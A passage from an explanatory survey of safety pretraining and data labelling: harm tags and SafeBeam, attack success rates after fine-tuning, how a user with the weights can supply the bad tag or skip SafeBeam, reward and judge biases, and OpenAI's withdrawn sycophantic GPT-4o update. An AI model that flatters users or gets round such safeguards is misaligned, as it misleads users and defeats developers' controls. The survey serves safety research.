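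Wrongly flagging a page does less harm here than with a filter, because the page's subject stays in the training data. But rewriting can lose information too. In one example, the original page is about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the excerpt of the rewrite that the paper prints, a parent explains to a child that lynchings were a painful part of history, with no mention of the place, the date or the souvenir trade.

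Rewriting also takes far more computation than classifying. By the usual rough estimate, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six. Generating the project's 100 billion tokens of rewritten text with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about a quarter as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The proportion would be much smaller for a developer training a large model on the same text.

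### A tag that the model learns to predict

Unlike the good and bad tags, the harmfulness tag used by Maini and colleagues appears at random positions throughout each unsafe passage, making up about 5% of its length, and never appears in safe text. The model therefore learns to give the tag a higher probability when a passage is harmful, and that probability works as a built-in harm classifier.

SafeBeam, the team's method for generating text, uses this probability. It is a version of beam search, in which a model develops several candidate answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. SafeBeam adds a check at every step:

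1. Extend each candidate answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, compute the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
4. Keep the most probable answers from the remaining half.

SafeBeam compares candidates only with each other, so it discards half of them even when all are harmless and keeps some even when all are harmful.

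### From 38.8% to 8.4%

The headline result of *Safety Pretraining* is a fall in the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. The rates depend heavily on when the researchers measured them:

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning with safety data | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
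| After further fine-tuning on maths problems | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 8.4%. The models gave similar results immediately after instruction tuning, because ordinary safety fine-tuning had already stopped almost all the harmful answers. The benefit of safety pretraining appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models again on GSM8K's harmless maths problems. This undid most of the standard model's safety training, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues had found with other harmless datasets. Safety pretraining reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, and the figure still rose from 0.7% to 23.0%.

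Maini and colleagues also added the measures one at a time and repeated the maths fine-tuning for each version:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 23.0% |
| With tags and SafeBeam added | 8.3% |

The tags and SafeBeam together account for the largest drop, nearly 15 points. Rewriting and refusals each account for 8 to 10 points. According to the preprint's text, the moral lessons produced the largest gain from any of the data and the final rate was 20.0%, but its chart shows 23.0%. By either figure, the lessons helped less than the rewriting or the refusals. The team added the measures in only one order, so a measure might look more or less useful if added earlier or later.

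When the team introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, the rate after maths fine-tuning was about 30%, compared with about 8% when pretraining included the tags. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' findings in much smaller models. The same doubt applies, because the model with tags in pretraining had far more tagged text to learn from.

The safer models did about as well on standard tests. Average scores ranged from 42.7% to 43.5% across the versions without tags, and from 27% to 29% on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%. These MMLU scores are too close to chance to show whether the method protects detailed knowledge. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the safety-pretrained model gave helpful answers more often than the standard one, although the preprint's introduction mentions a modest increase in over-refusal.

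### Does a model need to read harmful text?

Training on safe pages alone made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests (second row of the table). Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Sam and colleagues found something similar when they varied the start of the safety measures. They trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, then added the rewritten pages, refusals and other measures. With ordinary text generation, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe after pretraining, and those that started the measures at 20% or 60% were the safest. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best, presumably because the model had the most time to learn what the tag goes with. After fine-tuning on maths, models using ordinary generation were safest if the measures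 had started at 0% or 20%.

Starting at 20% therefore looks reasonable for a developer who can't count on SafeBeam. But starting later also means less safety data in total, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity either.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about toxic language, based on small models trained on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the base models write more toxically but also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. Methods that adjust a model's internal activity could then remove the toxicity with less damage to other abilities. Sam and colleagues report a similar effect in their own models. Simple classifiers separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in the models' internal representations when the safety measures started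 earlier, especially when those measures included tags.

Evidence is mixed on whether keeping harmful text also preserves knowledge. In the study of timing, the model with safety measures from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, and the model trained only on safe text answered 6.0%. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model trained only on safe pages scored 34.6% on the same test, and the one with rewritten pages scored 33.0%.

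These results are compatible with the success of filtering out knowledge of weapons. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts are easier to remove than a willingness to comply.

### From source tags to 844 features

A tag can describe a document's source instead of its harmfulness. MeCo, a 2025 method from Gao and colleagues, puts the source, such as a web address, before the text, but leaves it out in the last part of training so that the model also works without it. *Steerable by Design* credits MeCo with making pretraining more efficient and with reducing harmful output when a developer supplies a suitable source at the start of the prompt.

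The same paper uses source tags to explain why an ordinary model is easy to lead astray. Suppose the training data comes only from Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without tags must in effect guess the source from the earlier text and average two predictions:

$$P(\text{token}) = w \, P_{\text{Wikipedia}}(\text{token}) + (1 - w) \, P_{\text{Reddit}}(\text{token})$$

Here $w$ is the probability that the model assigns to Wikipedia as the source, and the other two terms are its next-token predictions given each source. Whoever writes the earlier text controls $w$. For example, a few sentences in the style of Reddit lower it, and the model's continuation becomes more like Reddit. If the developer supplies the source, the model doesn't have to infer it from the text.

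Controlling a model with tags in the text has two weaknesses. The developer must choose the tags before pretraining, so controlling another attribute later could mean training a new model. The tags also go into the same input as the user's text. *Steerable by Design* tries to fix both weaknesses with a larger set of labels and a separate input for them.

The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens. The researchers started with 65,536 features from one of Google's Gemma models. With the help of a language model, they removed rare, very common and unclear features, then grouped the remaining features that had similar meanings. This left 844 features, each with a written description. A feature counts as active in a passage if it responds to any token there. During training, the labels mark some features as present and others as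 absent, and omit the rest.

A separate part of the model, the encoder, processes these labels. The part that writes text can read from the encoder but can't change anything in it, so no sentence in a prompt can overwrite the labels. The authors also had to make the model rely on them. In the notation of information theory, the most that the labels can improve its predictions is

$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F)$$

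where $Y$ is the next passage, $C$ is the earlier text, $F$ is the set of labels and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about $Y$. If the earlier text already makes the next passage easy to predict, the labels add little and the model has little reason to use them. The authors therefore spliced passages together to make the earlier text a worse guide. The formula also suggests a limit for good and bad tags. In a document that is toxic throughout, the tag on the tenth sentence adds hardly anything to the nine before it.

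According to the paper, the resulting 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, responds more strongly to steering than comparable open models do to prompts or to changes in their internal activity. It also withstood attack prompts that defeated those methods. A repeat of the test compared a 400-million-parameter model with a conventional model of the same size and training recipe. This comparison is more informative because it comes closer to isolating the effect of the separate input.

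### Leaving out the tag, or choosing the bad one

A conditionally trained model without a tag has to infer one from the text. Suppose it writes a toxic sentence 0.1% of the time after a good tag and 20% of the time after a bad tag. If an ordinary prompt makes a bad tag 5% likely, the overall rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1%. If an abusive prompt makes a bad tag 80% likely, the rate is about 16%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the good tag matters most when the prompt is hostile. Since the tags are tokens, the model can also write one itself partway through an answer. Korbak and colleagues prevented this in the toxicity tests by setting the probability of both tags to zero after the opening one.

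After the maths fine-tuning, the safety-pretrained model has an attack success rate of 8.3% with SafeBeam and 23.0% with ordinary generation. Ordinary generation is the default in most software, so someone who downloads the model needs no skill to leave SafeBeam out.

A user who can supply the bad tag can get bad text even more easily, because conditional training has taught the model what kind of text follows that tag. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the good tag itself and delete any tags from users' messages, but a user who can download the weights can choose the bad tag. The 844 features have the same problem. They enter through a separate input, so someone who can only write prompts can't set them directly, but anyone running the model can. If nobody sets them, the model predicts them from the text so far, and a hostile prompt can influence them again.

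Filtering has an advantage for detailed information, because a model can't use a tag to retrieve what it never learned. Tags and rewriting are better suited to tone and to how readily a model complies, where the model needs to recognise what it should avoid. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar separation during fine-tuning, by including a request for the bad behaviour in the training prompt.

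There is little evidence from large models. Controlled comparisons of the methods used models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Google tagged only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, released in 2023, and Korbak and colleagues cite the model's good results on toxicity. This suggests that a developer may not have to label a whole corpus, but toxicity is also the easiest of these harms to label. A larger model may be better at recognizing what kind of text a tag stands for, but it may also be better at inferring from a hostile prompt that the tag is wrong. The experiments on small models don't show which effect would be stronger.

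## How reliable are human labels?

Filters, tags and preference pairs all reflect the judgements of whoever labelled the data, and many of those judgements originally came from people. Most labels have no answer key to check against, so developers give the same items to several annotators and measure how often they agree.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Two annotators who both think a vacuum cleaner is safe for cleaning up spilled mercury will agree on a bad answer. Low agreement is still a warning, because it means that some labels are wrong or the question has no single right answer.

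### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be misleading, since two people who labelled at random would still agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

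Suppose two annotators each say yes to 70% of items and agree on 80% of all items. By chance, both would say yes to 49% of items (0.7 × 0.7) and both would say no to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare labels. If two annotators each flag 50 of 1,000 web pages as harmful, but only 10 of those pages overlap, they agree on 920 pages, or 92%. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.16.

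*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, lists two other common measures, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha can also be used with missing labels and ordered scales, such as 1 to 5. When two annotators use an ordered scale, researchers often choose a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

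### Comparing published figures

Bai and colleagues found raw agreement of about 63% on roughly 320 comparisons from Anthropic's data, which they described as poor. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two groups of four people label sentences from the written reasoning of models that were complying with harmful requests. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other.

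These figures aren't directly comparable. The 63% includes agreement by chance. If chance agreement on a choice between two replies is 50%, then 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. The 63% also measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers, while the kappas measure agreement among annotators within a group. Bai and colleagues suspect their sample was unlucky, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

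The annotators and tasks also differed. Bai and colleagues chose crowd workers for how well they wrote and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Kakkar and colleagues gave 12 candidates a screening test and kept the 8 who scored above 60%. These annotators chose from 16 defined categories, with particular attention to pairs that are easy to confuse. For example, "this activity is illegal" acknowledges a risk if the model then refuses, but is only a show of safety if it then helps.

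The two groups labelled 691 sentences from 13 pieces of reasoning. This was probably the same sample the researchers had used to develop their categories, since the two samples were the same size. Agreement on new material could therefore be lower.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the individual labels behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), graduate students rated replies from Anthropic's data. For *VISTA* (2025), students with training in linguistics checked the factual accuracy of statements written by models.

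| Source | Judgement | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Better of two replies | Raw | 63% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly rankings of answers | Raw | 73% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Better of two answers, and by how much | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Gap between two helpfulness scores | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Quality from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | 0.48 |
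| Kakkar and colleagues | One of 16 categories | Fleiss' kappa | 0.74 and 0.80 |
| *VISTA* | Factual accuracy | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.83 |

The table suggests that people agree more about facts and well-defined categories than about which answer they prefer, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ. Screening doesn't fully explain the differences in agreement. OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

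### Careless annotators and unclear questions

Some annotators rush or give every item the same label. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reviews earlier research in which crowd workers considered this more acceptable when a task paid badly. Some also lie to qualify for work. In one experiment, about twice as many people claimed to have an autistic child when a task required it. In Anthropic's red-teaming data, Liu found a conversation with instructions for making a petrol bomb that was rated near the harmless end of the scale, which looks like a careless label.

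Careful annotators can also be inconsistent without noticing. In experiments by Beck and colleagues, people rated a tweet as less hateful if they had just read a worse one, and became slightly less likely to flag tweets as the task went on. Splitting two questions across separate screens also changed the labels. Showing each annotator the items in a different random order stops the order effects from always affecting the same items.

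Even careful annotators disagree when the question is unclear. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues first asked crowd workers for one overall preference between two answers, and the workers agreed 61.65% of the time. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, probably because the workers no longer had to balance the two.

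### Are some items simply hard?

If some items were inherently difficult, annotators should disagree about them however a researcher phrased the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with 720 prompts, each with two replies. Two of 33 students labelled each item. Both rated each reply from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better reply and marked how much better it was.

Agreement between students was similar in the two formats, with weighted kappas of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences. This is some evidence against the common belief that preferences are more reliable than ratings. But the students disagreed about different items in each format, and the correlation between an item's disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2. A student who judged the same pair in both formats reached the same verdict only 60% of the time.

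Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format. But each item had only two annotators, so one mistake could make an easy item look difficult, and chance probably explains part of the mismatch between formats. The instructions also left "quality" undefined by design. A stricter guideline might have reduced disagreement in both formats and made the hard items easier to identify.

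Removing the items with the largest disagreements, about a tenth of the data, raised kappa to 0.70 or more. Removing them was bound to raise agreement, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

### Differences of taste and value

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in preference data. Each pair in MultiPref had labels from four annotators, and each pair in HelpSteer2 had labels from three to five. By their definition, annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and marked one or more causes for each:

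| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other has 53, so people could easily disagree about which is better. Overall, the researchers attribute more than 75% of the disagreements at least partly to individual preferences or unclear prompts. This figure is approximate because their agreement about the causes was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

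Harm labels also depend on annotators' values. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States about their beliefs and had them all rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57). Conservative participants also rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and they rated posts in African American English as more toxic.

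Race itself made less difference. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, again linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts. The link with politics was no longer significant, although this study used shorter questionnaires and only six ratings per post.

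These findings are correlations, and the participants don't represent the whole country, but they show why developers shouldn't treat high agreement as proof of good harm labels. Annotators with similar beliefs could agree almost perfectly and still give different labels from another group. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs.

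A developer can reduce carelessness with checks and confusion with better guidelines. Differences of value require a decision about whose judgement should count.

### What a majority vote discards

Developers usually combine several labels by majority vote, which works well when annotators make mistakes independently. If five such annotators are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

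A majority label also doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. Liu gives the example of six annotators, four of whom call a text toxic. The majority label is "toxic", the same as if all six had agreed. Liu suggests keeping the split as a soft label, 67% toxic and 33% not toxic, so that the model doesn't become overconfident.

Some datasets lose this information even earlier. Bai and colleagues let workers say how strongly they preferred a reply, but dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their analysis.

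They then tested whether reward models could distinguish divisive pairs from pairs that annotators agreed on, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Those trained on every annotator's label scored 0.44 and 0.49. They were less confident overall, but still gave each answer a single reward, so they could not represent a split between annotators.

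Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each answer a range of rewards, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. For two answers A and B, the difference in reward follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B, \; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people judging similar answers similarly. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference.

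Suppose the average difference between answers A and B is zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, about 90% of annotators should call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, about 45% should have a strong preference, half of them for each answer. An ordinary reward model would give A and B equal rewards in both cases.

The new models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. The improvement is modest, but a developer could use such a model to find divisive pairs and exclude them from training or treat them separately. Another approach, jury learning, keeps each annotator's labels separate, predicts how each would vote, and lets the developer choose who sits on the jury.

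### Confident, long and agreeable answers

None of these methods corrects a mistake that most annotators share, such as the common bias towards confident answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues had models write answers that varied in assertiveness. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and the tone also affected how they judged errors. Overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive.

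Annotators also favour longer answers on average, though Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about length. A longer answer can be more useful, but preferring it is a mistake when annotators reward details they haven't checked.

Bai and colleagues told their crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The reward model trained on their labels could also favour detailed but inaccurate replies. In one test, it scored such an account of US presidential elections far above a reply that admitted not knowing the answer. The researchers had written that example themselves, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

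Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues described the replies in Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features and estimated how well each one predicted which reply workers preferred. Agreeing with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made workers more likely to prefer a reply.

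Agreeing with a user who is right is perfectly reasonable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three human preference datasets. They measured how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
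|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The overall preference for agreement was weak, and in two of them it was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. This casts doubt on the explanation that models flatter users because annotators generally like flattery.

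Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its raters compare answers to their own messages, and they strongly preferred agreement when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values, and these annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answers in such cases. A language model graded the answers for this study. Its grades matched the researchers' on about 92% of a test sample, so small differences such as the −2.3% call for some caution.

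### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Even a weak preference in the labels may have a large effect, because reinforcement learning keeps pushing a model towards whatever earns a higher reward. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

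In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it noted can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI attributed the problem to the combination, its account doesn't establish how much the ratings alone contributed.

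Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its scores in automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial and the new reward both depended on users' reactions, so the trial was a poor way to detect a model that pleased people too much.

### Annotators who use language models

A developer who pays for human labels may receive a model's labels instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to summarise the abstracts of research papers. Using keystroke records and a classifier that detects model-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

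Summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot, so the share may be lower for tasks such as choosing between two answers. The estimate also comes from one small study in 2023, and both the models and workers' habits have changed since.

Agreement statistics may not reveal that annotators are secretly consulting language models. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the preferences of pairs of language models and found kappas of 0.75 or more, well above the students' 0.40. If many annotators consulted similar models, their agreement could therefore rise while their labels became less independent. Beck also describes older threats to independence, including workers who share accounts or exchange tips in online forums.

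Recording keystrokes or blocking copy and paste makes it harder for workers to use language models covertly, but they can still read a model's answer on another screen. Surveillance also adds to the burden on people who may depend on the income. Beck notes that this dependence may lead crowd workers to misreport why they do annotation work.

### Reading disturbing text for a living

Annotators who label harm have to read harmful text. Bai and colleagues warned their red-teaming workers about upsetting material and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. Not every annotator has had that choice. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama had labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could build a toxicity detector. The four workers *Time* interviewed said the job had left them mentally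 scarred and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful.

These conditions may also affect the labels. Someone who has read hundreds of violent passages may become less sensitive to the next one. The gradual fall in flagging that Beck and co-authors measured fits this explanation, but boredom or practice could also cause it. Having a model label the worst material spares people some of this work, but people must still check a sample of its labels.

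### From crowd workers to experts

As models improve, fewer people can spot their mistakes. A crowd worker can tell whether a reply is rude, but probably not whether a proof is correct or a drug dose is safe. AI companies have therefore hired more doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers to write and grade answers. In September 2025, *Business Insider* reported that xAI had laid off about 500 general annotators and planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

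Higher pay attracts more workers and makes it easier to recruit experts, but it doesn't reliably make the same people more accurate, according to several studies that Beck reviews. Expertise isn't always necessary. In one study of classifying occupations, experts and laypeople had similar levels of agreement. Researchers have also helped non-experts approach expert performance by breaking a difficult judgement into easier ones, such as asking whether two fish look alike instead of asking which species they belong to.

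Experts are most useful when a question has a right answer that other people can't easily check. A toxicologist would reject advice to vacuum up spilled mercury, however confident it sounded, but has no special authority on how long an answer should be or how offensive a joke is.

Experts in the same field can also disagree. Beck warns that because experts are scarce, developers rely on a few of them and assume that their labels are correct. A developer who pays for only one expert label per item cannot measure this disagreement, so a second expert needs to label at least a sample of the items.

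## How reliable are automated labels?

Automated annotators can label far more text than people can, and they don't get tired or upset. But a developer often uses a single annotator for a whole dataset, so one flaw in it can produce the same wrong label thousands of times. Different kinds of annotator tend to make different mistakes.

| Annotator | Reliable for | Typical mistake with the mercury example |
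|---|---|---|
| Rule | Finding an exact pattern | Flags a warning against vacuum cleaners along with advice to use one |
| Program check | Anything a program can count or calculate | Passes dangerous advice in three bullet points |
| Trained classifier | Text similar to its training examples | Repeats the errors of whoever labelled those examples |
| LLM judge | Applying a written guideline to varied text | Prefers the wrong answer because it is longer or comes first |

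Rules and program checks both run fixed code. A rule uses a pattern as a sign of something else, such as the word "vacuum" as a sign of bad advice. A program check tests exactly what the developer asked for, such as the number of bullet points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes training on such checks as replacing subjective preferences with rewards that can be checked externally.

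A trained classifier can detect patterns that nobody has written a rule for, but it learns its standard from its training examples, as the classifiers for web text did. An LLM judge needs only instructions, and it can distinguish a warning from a recommendation. Unlike the other annotators, it may also give a different label when somebody rewords the prompt or swaps the order of the answers.

### How an LLM judge labels a pair

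Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used Google's PaLM 2 Large to label pairs of summaries in four steps:

1. The prompt gives the judge a rubric, the original text and both summaries. The detailed rubric defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.
2. The judge writes an explanation of which summary is better.
3. The researchers add the explanation to the prompt and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token, rescaled to add up to one.
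4. They repeat the process with the summaries in the opposite order and average the two results.

If the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label for A is the average, 0.7. This is a soft label like those in Constitutional AI.

The detailed rubric and the explanation together raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help with summaries, and eight of them lowered agreement to 69.8%.

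Some developers also ask for a verdict many times and take the majority, as Banerjee and colleagues did with 32 votes per pair. Lee and colleagues similarly sampled 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the resulting probabilities, but agreement with people fell to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. They suspect the sampled explanations were worse than the single explanation the judge wrote without randomness.

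### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Repeated votes reduce the randomness in a judge's verdicts, but they can't remove a bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, treat the judge's labels as biased observations of human preference. Let $g$ be the probability that a person prefers answer A, and $\tilde{g}$ the probability that the judge does. If $z_j$ is 1 when the judge votes for A and 0 otherwise, then over $m$ votes

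$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \approx \tilde{g}$$

More votes bring the average closer to $\tilde{g}$, whatever the value of $g$. Suppose 40% of people prefer A but the judge votes for A 70% of the time. A single vote then goes against most people's preference 70% of the time. The majority of 33 independent votes goes against it about 99% of the time, which makes the judge look very consistent.

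Adding a few human labels hardly changes this. With 1,000 human labels and 99,000 from the judge on similar pairs, the combined share for A would be 69.7%. Xia and colleagues instead have the judge label the human-labelled pairs too, which shows how far its labels depart from people's. They then subtract the difference from the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}} - \big( \mathcal{L}^{H}_{\text{judge}} - \mathcal{L}^{H}_{\text{people}} \big)$$

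The first term is the loss on the large set that only the judge labelled. The bracket uses the human-labelled pairs, once with the judge's labels and once with the human labels. The same correction applied to the shares in the example would subtract 30 points from 70% and recover 40%. If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, the method also reweights the human-labelled pairs to match the larger set. The researchers report results close to those from training entirely on human labels, but the correction depends on having good human labels for comparable pairs.

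### RLAIF compared with RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, relies on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) relies on a model's. Constitutional AI had already used AI labels for harm, but it changed the labelling instructions as well as the annotator. Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison. For each of three tasks, they trained one reward model on human labels and another on PaLM 2 Large's labels for the same pairs, so the two had equal amounts of data. They used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and people judged the results:

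| Result | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. When people compared the two trained models directly, they chose the AI-labelled model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time.

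The AI labels differed from the human ones, and reward models trained on them predicted new human preferences less accurately. For summaries, accuracy was 74.2% with AI labels and 79.3% with human labels. For harmlessness, it was 69.7% and 72.1%, yet the AI labels produced the more harmless model. This may be because the human labels were noisy, as they came from the Anthropic data in which researchers and crowd workers often disagreed.

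Agreement with people is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful a label is. In another test, a better prompt raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the resulting model's summaries 59% of the time. But the reward model trained on these labels was less accurate at predicting human preferences, at 74.2% compared with 77.9%.

Lee and colleagues compare the 78% figure with agreement of 73% to 77% among people, but they tested the judge only on pairs where the human annotator had a confident preference. Those pairs are probably easier to judge.

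The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback spread from preference labels to evaluation, and then to rubric-based rewards for tasks without checkable answers. The 2026 survey still cites Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI labels can match human ones on summaries and dialogue. The evidence for that claim comes from one family of 2023 models and from tasks that need little expert knowledge. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

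### Order and length

To measure order bias, Lee and colleagues gave each judge the same pair of summaries twice, swapping their positions the second time. A judge that picks the same position both times has chosen a different summary each time.

| Judge | Same position chosen after the swap | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | 62.7% |

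When PaLM 2 Large chose the same position even after the two answers were swapped, it chose the first 94% of the time, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second. A developer therefore can't assume that every judge favours the first answer, and needs to run each pair in both orders or at least randomise the order.

Zheng and colleagues (2023), whom Xia and colleagues cite, found that LLM judges can favour longer answers. Swapping the order of the answers does not correct this bias. The clearest test for it is to lengthen an answer without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the advice about gloves in different words, and check whether the judge prefers the longer version.

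People also tend to favour longer text, so the judge's bias matters most where it is stronger than theirs. In the summary experiment, both kinds of label lengthened summaries by about the same amount, from an average of 132 characters for the starting model to 164 with AI labels and 161 with human labels. After a statistical correction for length, people's preference for the trained models over the starting one fell to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels.

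### Favouring its own text

Zheng and colleagues also found that judges can favour models similar to themselves. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) linked this bias to recognition, finding that judges could identify their own text and tended to prefer it. This preference isn't always a mistake, because the judge's own answer may be better. Separating bias from good judgement requires human verdicts on the same answers.

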